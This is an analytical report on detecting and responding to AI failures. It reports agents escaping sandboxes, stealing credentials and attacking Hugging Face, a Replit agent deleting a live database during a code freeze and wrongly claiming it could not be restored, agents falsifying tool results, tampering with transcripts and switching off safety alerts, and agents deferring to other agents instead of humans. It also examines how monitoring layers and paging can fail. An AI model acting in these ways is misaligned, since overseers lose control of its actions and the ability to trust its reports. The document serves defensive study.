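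Detection had improved little, if at all. As in 2025, users noticed the decline first, and Anthropic found their early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The bug took 15 days to fix, compared with 30 for the routing error, but the other two server faults had lasted only eight or nine days before their first rollbacks. The new faults were in the software around the model, and Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were healthy. This is encouraging and may be a result of the continuous evaluations it had promised in 2025, although Anthropic does not make that connection.

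The delay arose partly because staff were not using quite the same product as customers. InfoQ (2026) lists this among the main causes, along with evaluations too narrow to catch the effect of the instruction to write briefly. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change at once. It could have run the same tests before the release, and it now intends to run them for every change to these instructions.

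Stella Laurenzo, a user, found some evidence that pass rates would not have shown. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing the code to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but counting such actions is promising because nobody has to decide whether each task succeeded, and because an agent's behaviour may change well before its success rate visibly falls.

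### What the remedies cost

Continuous evaluation on live systems takes computing time and upkeep. A company that wants to save money would do better to choose its tasks carefully than to run a daily test of only 50, which at a 90% success rate would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Kübler and colleagues ran one large benchmark ten times with some added randomness and found that the scores on almost half of its questions never changed. Dropping those questions would nearly halve the cost and still keep at least 85% of the questions whose scores changed when the model really changed. Tasks that no version can pass are equally useless for this purpose, and they may be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

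The tests must also use the product as customers do. A fresh session on an internal build would never have triggered the Claude Code bug, no matter how often Anthropic ran the test.

A company can also keep a random group of users on the previous version and compare them with everyone else. Outside changes, such as harder tasks or a wave of bad press, affect both groups and so are less likely to distort the comparison. However, the company has to maintain two versions, and the users on the old one wait longer for improvements. The comparison would also miss a routing error that affected both versions equally. The previous version may itself have a fault, as the March version of GPT-4o did when OpenAI returned to it, so it would be sensible to keep an older version for occasional tests. Anthropic has adopted a milder form of this remedy. It will now release changes that might make Claude Code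 less intelligent in stages, after a waiting period and broader tests.

Complaints are much more informative when engineers can see which server produced the answer. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets one complaint per 1,000. A fault then affects the servers that handle 0.8% of requests, making complaints about their answers five times as likely. The daily total rises from about 1,000 to 1,032, which nobody would notice, since chance alone often moves it by 30 or more. But complaints about the affected servers' answers would rise from the usual eight to 40, which is very unlikely to be chance.

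OpenAI built such a system for its coding agent, Codex, after users complained in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by the Codex team, explains that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product measures had shown a problem. Engineers changed the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. The team also found a bug in how Codex chose tokens and later confirmed that it could explain reports of the agent switching languages mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to show up in an average.

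The team sorted through more than 100 reports a day, assigned a group of engineers to the search full time and moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers, but it still missed at least one fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a slowdown that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025 in version 0.43 of the Codex program. The team's evaluations covered every version from 0.40 onwards and found no decline in performance. The slowdown affected only certain users' setups and produced no obvious error messages. Fitch, a user, reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after its release, and included the cause and a way to reproduce it. A fix followed the next day. This is Fitch's own account, but it suggests that one report that identifies the cause and shows how to reproduce the fault can be more useful than hundreds of vague ones.

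Complaints also tend to reach the wrong people first. Chen and colleagues found that staff had to reassign many AI incidents between teams because people rather than monitors had reported them. AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than other incidents, though reassignment was probably not the only reason.

Expert testers' unease is the easiest signal to collect but the hardest to act on. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases because of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Testers will sometimes object to a harmless change, and the company will delay an improvement for nothing. Such delays seem acceptable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so even if testers had objected to all of them, a week's delay each time would have added up to five weeks. Staff could use the week to turn a vague impression into a test, for example by giving the old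 and new versions some bad business ideas and counting how often each one praises them. Such a test was feasible in 2025, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation three years earlier.

Someone still has to be willing to hold back a version that users like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, six months after the flattery episode, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

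## OpenAI's rebuilt monitoring and paging system

An agent in a training run or an internal test has no users to complain when it misbehaves, so its developer has to notice. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the July 2026 evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. It has since extended them to most of its work with advanced models and tightened the rules on how staff respond when a monitor flags something. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August sets out the new rules, and its post of 29 October describes the monitors. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post of 18 November, covers the wider set of protections around them.

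### From the first check to a page

The monitors have to check an enormous amount of material, nearly all of it harmless, so OpenAI starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more on fewer cases at each step. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, the check that needs the least computing power uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms as a result. It is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next step.

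A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, another model, also working as an agent, investigates. It can check what the evaluation was for, read earlier transcripts to reconstruct the sequence of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

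OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The security investigator looks for cases where someone may need to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. This division should keep research questions out of the on-call engineer's queue.

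For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with other evidence, including network logs and records of earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to page a human. Where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Some critical alerts can also pause the work automatically.

| Work that OpenAI monitors | Activation probes | Model reviewer and investigating agent | Check against logs | Paging, as of 29 October |
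| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Skipped | Yes | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex, the coding agent | Skipped | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Office hours |
| Other internal work | Yes | Yes | Skipped | Office hours |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.)

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. It monitors most workloads for less capable models that are still above the level of GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used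 for the monitored output, although this varies a lot with the type of work.

In frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. A turn can take a long time, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Training continues while the monitors run, so they can limit what follows a flagged action but cannot prevent the action itself. Anthropic's newer classifier for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs.

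Customers get less protection. OpenAI has adapted the system for outside use of models that exceed its critical threshold for hacking ability, but it does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those made through its Chat Completions API. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will not retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. A company that runs agents on these models therefore needs someone to receive the alerts, or they may go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

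### Half an hour to show that an alarm is false

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, are meant to page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

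Under the last rule, an engineer who is still unsure about an alert after half an hour no longer has to justify stopping or find a manager willing to accept the disruption. The same rule would have required the on-call staff who let the June run continue to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult because they knew the agents were moving through the network.

Pausing by default makes sense when a needless pause costs much less than a missed failure. Suppose that pausing an evaluation for no reason costs $20,000 and letting a real escape continue costs $2 million. If p is the chance that the alert is real, pausing is the cheaper choice when:

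p × $2,000,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

This is true whenever p is above about 1%, so an engineer who waits until danger seems more likely than not will wait far too long. But if a needless pause costs $1 million, as it might for a very large training run, the break-even chance rises to 33%. The rule is therefore easier to defend for evaluations than for training, unless staff can cheaply resume a paused run from a saved copy.

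The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Under the rule, with a page within 15 minutes and a pause 30 minutes later, the runs would have stopped by about 12:48. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read stored secrets at 14:43 and took over the underlying machine at 15:59, so that pause would probably have prevented both.

Even so, if an agent misbehaves just after a check, the response may take 75 minutes. The next check may be 30 minutes away, the page may take another 15 minutes and the responders another 30. On 26 June, agents went from a forged administrator token to two new administrator accounts in 22 minutes. On 11 July, they posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. A pause after 75 minutes would have come too late to stop either step, but early enough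 to prevent most of what followed.

#### What counts as a false alarm

Responders can still avoid applying the rule by deciding that strange behaviour is normal, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things. To address this, OpenAI is creating a list of severity-based triggers, which are behaviours that staff must escalate regardless of their own judgement. The examples in the August report include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. The message board that a team saw in May would have counted as unauthorised coordination. The list was still under development in August.

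The triggers apply to what employees notice as well as to automated flags. OpenAI's September disclosure framework also starts from cases that employees flag, which IT Masters Mag's *Desalineación de modelos de OpenAI* says are sorted by complexity, the involvement of outsiders, security vulnerabilities and the risk of misuse. But that framework governs publication, while the triggers determine who must act now, which is more urgent.

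For reinforcement learning, OpenAI plans to set thresholds that separate behaviour it must contain at once from behaviour it can correct during training or before the next run. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff also track flags throughout a run and use them to decide whether to continue, change or pause it. A slow rise in minor misbehaviour may therefore lead staff to change the run even if no single case would justify paging anyone.

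#### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may make the main decisions, including whether to pause the activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts may be as important as the power to pause, because the attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI launched after repairing its server. But the August report sets a burden of proof only for continuing after an alert, not for restarting. A sensible rule would require whoever wants to restart to show that the cause is gone and that a monitor would catch another attempt.

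Responders also need tools that can stop a run, and in July OpenAI took five days to stop all use of the main model involved. The August plan included tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that cuts off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. A program that an agent had already started on another company's server would presumably keep running, so responders would still have to look for anything the agent left behind.

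The right to stop a run is useless if nobody answers the page. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically in that case. By October, the planned safeguard was a pause if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, but OpenAI had not finished it. A pause is a better automatic response than termination because staff can reverse it if the alert turns out to be false. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's 29 September guidelines for reinforcement learning go further and recommend an alert that pages the on-call person and pauses the run automatically.

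### Why most pages still wait for office hours

The August report describes round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. In the October account, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night or at the weekend. OpenAI explains that false alarms prevent it from extending this to every kind of work.

On that description, evaluations belong to the office-hours group, which is odd because all three of OpenAI's alerts in June and July fell on weekends. The 19 July alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A page sent then and held until 9 a.m. on Monday would have waited 28 hours, whereas the actual response took five and a half. OpenAI's separate security tools did reach people that Sunday, and some critical alerts can now pause work without a human, so the gap is smaller than those times suggest.

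#### Ten bad turns in a million

An invented example helps explain the gap. Suppose a company's agents complete a million turns a day, of which ten involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor flags 95% of the bad turns (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Even with these low error rates, it produces about 10,000 false flags a day and only nine or ten correct ones.

Now suppose that each flag has to pass further layers with the same accuracy, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one layer doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. The table shows what reaches the staff, who spend five minutes on each flag.

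| Layers that must all flag a turn | Bad turns caught, out of 10 | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Staff time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| Two | 9.0 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| Three | 8.6 | 1 | 90% | 48 minutes |

With one layer, the company would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to read the flags, whereas one person could read those left by three layers in under an hour. But three layers catch fewer bad turns, because a turn is missed if any layer fails to flag it. Together they catch 0.95³, or about 86%, so about ten bad turns a week would never reach a person.

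The assumption that the layers err independently is doubtful. When the first layer wrongly flags a harmless turn, the turn usually has some feature that looks suspicious, such as an agent searching for passwords in a hacking test, and the next layer may well flag it for the same reason. The reviewer and the investigating agent are also both language models reading much the same transcript. OpenAI has built monitors on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, so a monitor and the model it watches may treat some of the same behavior as normal.

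If the second and third layers each dismissed only 90% of the false flags that reached them, rather than 99%, about 100 a day would remain instead of one. Shared errors can, however, improve the catch rate in this arrangement. If all three layers missed exactly the same bad turns, they would together catch 95%, because the later layers would keep every bad turn the first had flagged. Shared errors in a chain like this are therefore dangerous mainly because they can cause too many pages.

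OpenAI's layers differ in useful ways. The probes read a model's internal activity rather than its words, and the investigating agent has access to more history than the reviewer. The check against network logs is probably the most independent, because a log records where a connection went regardless of what the agent wrote. That independence is a good reason to use the check before waking anyone, and perhaps to extend it to the work that is now exempt from it.

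The random 5% sample is a poor way to catch individual failures, but a fairly quick way to find out that the probes are missing a common kind of failure. In the example, the first layer misses one bad turn every two days, and the sample would include one of these only about every 40 days. But if the probes missed every case of a failure that happens ten times a day, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one case within a week.

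#### Tired responders

With 100 false pages a day and only eight or nine real ones, responders would learn to expect a false alarm. Under the new rule, a responder who can't settle a case within 30 minutes must pause the run, so if staff clear 90% of the false alarms in time, there will still be ten needless pauses a day. A responder who is tired, or whose colleagues are waiting for a training run to finish, may instead declare an alarm false on thin evidence. Anthropic's reviewers had already rejected some correct flags this way, even without a half-hour limit.

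Limiting the number of pages is therefore reasonable, even if it slows the response to some real cases. Switching paging off outside office hours is a crude way to do this, since the time of day does not affect how dangerous an alert is. For evaluations, which can be interrupted with little harm, it would be better for an alert at night to pause the run automatically, and staff could sort out the false alarms in the morning. The company could also have a second person review a random sample of dismissed alerts each week to check whether any were real.

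### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

Whom the alert could have protected depends on which escape OpenAI counted from. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and 30 hours earlier was 22:38 on 9 July. This fits the events of 9 July, when two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. However, other agents had been reaching the internet through the package server since shortly after midnight on 8 July. By 08:30 on 9 July, agents had also run code in a customer's workload at Modal,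 a cloud-computing company. If OpenAI counted from the virtual machine escapes, the alert would have come in time to protect Hugging Face but perhaps 14 hours too late for Modal's customer.

If OpenAI counted from the first internet access on 8 July, the alert would have come about 76 hours before the leak, and "more than 30 hours" would be an odd understatement. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes responders could have interrupted the agents before they accessed external services, which fits the earlier date better. Publishing the exact time of the replayed alert would resolve this.

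Even counting from the later time, if staff had taken as long to respond as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs about a day before the leak. The office-hours limit would not have delayed the page, because 22:38 UTC on that Thursday happened to be mid-afternoon in San Francisco.

But a replay tests only the monitor, and can't show whether a responder would have believed the alert. Like OpenAI's similar estimate in August, it also relies on hindsight and lacks an outside check. OpenAI gives no detection rates for its monitors in the October post.

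The September case is better evidence because it was a live incident and the agent escaped by a different route. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and got limited internet access from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In June, the alert came only the day after the agents took over the package server.

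Because 20 September was a Sunday, the case also shows the value of round-the-clock paging for training runs. If an evaluation had escaped in the same way that day, staff might not have responded until Monday, unless the alert had paused it automatically.

The 18 minutes end when human review begins, so they exclude the time taken to recognize and contain the failure. Still, this response went further than the one in June. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for what it says was 11 days. That is an expensive decision to make over limited internet access, and it suggests that the people in charge now take such flags seriously.

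One success is compatible with a wide range of detection rates. A monitor that catches only half of all escapes would still have a one-in-two chance of catching this one, and the escapes it missed would not appear in any post. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It could make the evidence much stronger by publishing every serious case it finds, including those that the monitors missed and a later review found, with the time from onset to detection.

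More broadly, the blogger thezvi argues in *openai shares some alignment problems* that iterative development can work if a company uses it to find the underlying problem, but that a company patching one issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The September escape lends this some support, since a model got out even after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its isolation. But OpenAI did more than correct the DNS settings. In its November post, it concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it now has its strongest models continuously try to break out of the new environment. These measures still address escapes rather than the tendency to attempt them, but removing internet access closes a whole class of escape routes at once.

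### When the alarm goes quiet

An absence of alerts may mean that every agent is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened and switched off alerts for a system meant to flag misbehaving models. Ordinary faults, such as an expired password, a full disk or a changed address for the on-call phone, can also stop alerts.

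A day without pages can be a sign that the alarm is broken. In the three-layer example, staff receive between nine and ten pages on an average day, and the chance of a day without any is less than one in 10,000. But better monitoring makes a quiet day harder to interpret. If a system pages someone only once a month, a broken alarm could go unnoticed for weeks.

The usual engineering solution is a heartbeat, a test signal that a system sends at regular intervals. For example, a company could feed a fake suspicious transcript into the monitor every ten minutes and have a separate system page someone if two in a row fail to produce an alert. Staff would then learn of a broken alarm within about 20 minutes. The test has to cover every step from the first check to the on-call phone, because a signal that only confirms the monitor is running would miss a fault in the paging system.

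The company should also compare the number of turns its agents complete with the number its monitors review. If agents complete a million turns and monitors review 900,000, someone needs to find the other 100,000, even if every test signal has arrived.

These checks work only if the agents can't change them. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool on 19 July, so a heartbeat checker that used the same credentials might have failed along with it. The checker needs its own accounts and its own way of reaching people, and staff should treat any change to alert settings as an alert. OpenAI's August plan includes decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. Its September guidelines also recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. If an alarm fails, the company can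 then at least search the transcripts for what happened while it was off.

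## Getting agents to report and repair their own failures

An agent could in principle report its own failure sooner and in more detail than anyone else, because it has the command it ran and the result that came back, while a monitor has to work out what the agent did from a transcript. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database. It described the deletion in detail, but only when the user asked, and it was wrong about the most useful point, telling him that the data could not be restored when it could.

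### The deleted database at Replit

The user was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent nine days building an app by telling the agent in plain English what he wanted. By then he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. According to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, he gave that instruction eleven times in capital letters.

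The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the user's posts day by day. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then wrote that if Replit had deleted his database since his last session, "there will be hell to pay". He seems to have found the loss himself when he came back to work, since no account mentions an alert from Replit or an unprompted report from the agent. The database held records of 1,206 executives and a similar number of companies.

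When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted a good deal. Fortune (2025) reports that it confessed to running commands without authorisation, "panicking" when database queries came back empty and ignoring the instruction to wait for human approval. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it wrote. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not help because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. (The Register dates his post about this to 19 July and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* to 18 July, which may just be a difference of time zones.)

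The agent correctly reported what it had done but wrongly said it could not be undone. A user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand. SaaStr attributes the mistake to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described the rollback as discarding "any database changes", so Lemkin could have checked. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

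Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced several changes. The most important was to give each app separate databases for development and live data, and to keep the agent out of the live one by default. The separation was still in beta testing when Replit described it on its blog, and was due to reach all users within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit also improved its restore feature, gave the agent access to its documentation and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

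Separating the databases is the best of these measures because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The planning mode is weaker. SaaStr doubts that it truly enforces a code freeze, and on 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds of Lemkin posting about the problem. Access to documentation should help, but what can be undone changes as the product changes. Replit's help page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now explains that an ordinary rollback leaves databases alone unless the user chooses otherwise, and that restoring the live database takes a separate procedure. An agent that relied on the 2025 guide would now make the opposite mistake and expect an ordinary rollback to restore the database.

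The announced changes did not include an alert to the user when an agent deletes live data, and SaaStr lists real-time monitoring for destructive actions among the features such tools still lack. A similar case in 2026 suggests the gap has remained. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the founder lifeof_jer, describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent then listed the safety rules it had broken, but again only when asked. Nobody seems to have independently verified the founder's account.

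### Hundreds of agents and no report

In both of those cases, a user was there to ask. Nobody was following the work of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the agents did not report what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity. A classifier flagged ten cases, of which three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone.

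That is fewer than one agent in 200, though many of the others recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One decided that another agent's uploads were malicious and that it should avoid them, but its quoted reasoning contains nothing about telling anyone. The count may be a little low, because a similar search for falsified records missed some cases.

The analysis gives several reasons why agents stayed silent. Some thought that reporting was not their job. One noticed exposed credentials and considered reporting them, but concluded, "That's not my task" (the investigators' paraphrase). Others saw no way to reach a person. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned after finding what it called a massive security breach. But these agents did not look for a way to report, so the missing channel does not fully explain their silence.

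Others reported to the wrong place, the agents' own message board. One agent found a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment there. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. It first asked the board for consent, and a third agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The agents could therefore raise an objection, wait for a decision and obey it, but they treated the other agents as the authority, and most of those agents were taking part in the attack.

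The agents also had a reason to hide what they had done, because they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating to get an answer. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contain false results produced by such methods. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But an agent that expects to lose points for admitting a violation has an incentive to conceal it, whoever reads the transcript.

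### AIR: asking the agent after it acts

When an agent doesn't report its own failures, one way to detect them is to ask it a specific question whenever it does something risky. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this and then has the agent repair the damage. A developer writes rules in a simple format, and the agent's software applies them while the agent works.

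Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete a folder of old test results, and it deletes the current customer files instead. An AIR rule for this might look as follows. (The example is invented, but its structure is AIR's.)

```
rule @deleted_wrong_folder
trigger run_shell
check
  a folder that the task did not name has been deleted
remediate
  stop any deletion that is still running,
  restore the folder from the latest snapshot,
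  then confirm that its files match the snapshot
end
```

The trigger names a tool, here the one that runs shell commands. After each step, AIR checks only the rules for the tool the agent has just used, which saves time. But this rule would never run if the agent deleted the folder with a Python script, so the developer would need a second rule for Python.

The check is a question in plain language. The agent inspects its environment with whatever tools it has, here by listing the remaining folders, and compares what it finds with the latest result and the task's recent history. The task specified the folder "old-results", but that folder is still there and "customers" is gone, so the condition holds and AIR declares an incident.

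The agent then follows the remediation steps. It stops the deletion (containment) and copies the folder back from the snapshot (recovery). AIR also has the agent abandon its original task, because the task is already compromised.

Finally, AIR gives the agent the details of the incident and has it write a guardrail rule for the future:

```
rule @deleted_wrong_folder_precheck
trigger run_shell
check
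  plan suggests deleting a folder that the task does not name
block
end
```

AIR checks each plan the agent produces against this second rule, the guardrail, and blocks any action that violates it before a tool runs. In the example, the next agent that plans to delete "customers" would be stopped, but an agent that wrote only "tidy up the workspace" in its plan might still get through.

#### What the tests found

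Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all built on GPT-5, using tasks from existing collections of risky situations. One agent wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot and one used a web browser. People judged whether an incident had really happened and whether the response had worked. The table shows total results across the risk categories.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective new guardrail |
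| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 that could be repaired | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR was also fast. On average, a check took 7 to 12 seconds and the repair another 11 to 26, so a typical incident was over in well under a minute. Writing the new guardrail took longer, 36 to 94 seconds, but the damage was contained by then.

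When the researchers removed the explicit repair instructions and left the browser agent to work out its own response, the share of detected incidents that it repaired fell from 98% to 77%. The guardrails also reduced incidents. When the agent ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, it caused 54 incidents on the first run, six on the second and none on the third. This shows that AIR can stop a known failure from recurring, but gives less evidence about whether it can prevent new ones.

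The perfect repair score for code excludes 445 of the 567 coding incidents, which Xiao and colleagues treated as irreversible. These included eight deletions of sensitive files. AIR detected all eight and wrote a guardrail after each, but the files stayed deleted. The restore step in the invented rule works only if somebody has set up snapshots and kept them where the agent can't delete them. Lemkin had a working rollback, but the company in the 2026 post lost its backups along with its database.

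AIR also missed subtle faults more often. It detected only 19 of 30 incidents in which the agent's code left out a default case, and 22 of 30 in which the code was biased. The paper attributes these misses to the agent often failing to produce the intended fault, but this seems inconsistent with its method, which counts only tasks that led to an incident. A simpler explanation is that these faults change nothing visible in the environment, so an agent that did not notice the flaw while writing the code is unlikely to notice it a few seconds later.

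AIR raised no false alarms in 85 tests on harmless tasks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. None of the 85 was a coding task, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 for unrelated reasons. The tests measured only how often AIR wrongly flagged actions as incidents, not how often a growing set of guardrails would block legitimate plans. Harmless tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR running. The researchers suggest reducing this delay with a lightweight first filter or a small model that checks each step in parallel.

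A more basic limitation is that somebody has to foresee the failure. The researchers wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the detection rates are for failures they had anticipated. They also had GPT-5 write rules from a few examples, and detection ranged from 85% for code to 96% for the robot. Some of those rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but would miss other dangerous objects. Others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no copy.

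The agent that caused the incident also answers the check and carries out the repair. If it misunderstood the task, it may decide that "customers" was the right folder to delete. And if it has falsified the results of its own tools, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the check may rest on false evidence. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and propose that it pass uncertain cases to a person, but did not build this. In the version they tested, an agent could delete a folder, restore most of it and abandon its task without anyone being told.

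### Training models to confess

A rule can cover only the failures its author thought of. A more general approach is to train a model to disclose whatever it has done wrong. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a 2025 paper by Joglekar and colleagues. After answering, the model receives a request for a second output, the confession. In it, the model goes through the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it kept to the letter and spirit of each, and points out anything it was unsure about.

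In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that cheats and reports it may lose points for the cheating, so training can teach it not to report it. Joglekar and colleagues scored the model's confession only for honesty, separately from its answer. A model that tampered with a test to get a good mark could keep the mark and earn a further reward for admitting the tampering. This removes the penalty for honesty, the kind of penalty the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to avoid.

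The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, cheating on tests and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This encouraging figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all test cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The same 4.4% would mean that a model admits 78% of its violations if it misbehaves in 20% of tests, but only 45% if it misbehaves in 8%.

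OpenAI thinks that most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. Either the model did not realise that it had broken an instruction, or the instruction was ambiguous. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit came from asking the model to confess. An operator could get some of that benefit without special training by having every agent answer a few questions about its own conduct at the end of a task.

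The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. That is plausible for flagrant violations, where a convincing lie takes more effort than an admission. It is less certain for subtle ones, because the model grading the confession may not be able to determine the truth either, and training could then reward confessions that only sound frank. The rewards also have to stay separate outside the experiment. If a company uses confessions to decide which behaviour to penalise in the next round of training, models may learn to confess less.

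A confession at the end of a run also comes too late to limit much of the harm. An agent in the Hugging Face incident could run for days before anything asked it what it had done. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, a 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues, addresses this by training agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool while they are behaving deceptively. The training reduced the rate of undetected harm by more than outside monitors of similar ability did. It worked about as well when the misbehaviour looked innocent from outside, which is where monitors struggle most. However, the agents in these experiments were misbehaving on purpose, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that deletes the wrong folder and believes it has done its job.

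### What a self-report is worth

A good self-report can shorten two of the slowest intervals in an incident. It can let responders detect the failure as soon as it happens, and it can help them recognize the failure faster because it describes what happened. "I deleted the customer database during a code freeze" needs much less interpretation than a drop in the number of database queries. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders had to trace a network scan back to the company's own agents. A report from one of those agents could have alerted them to the scan and explained it at the same time.

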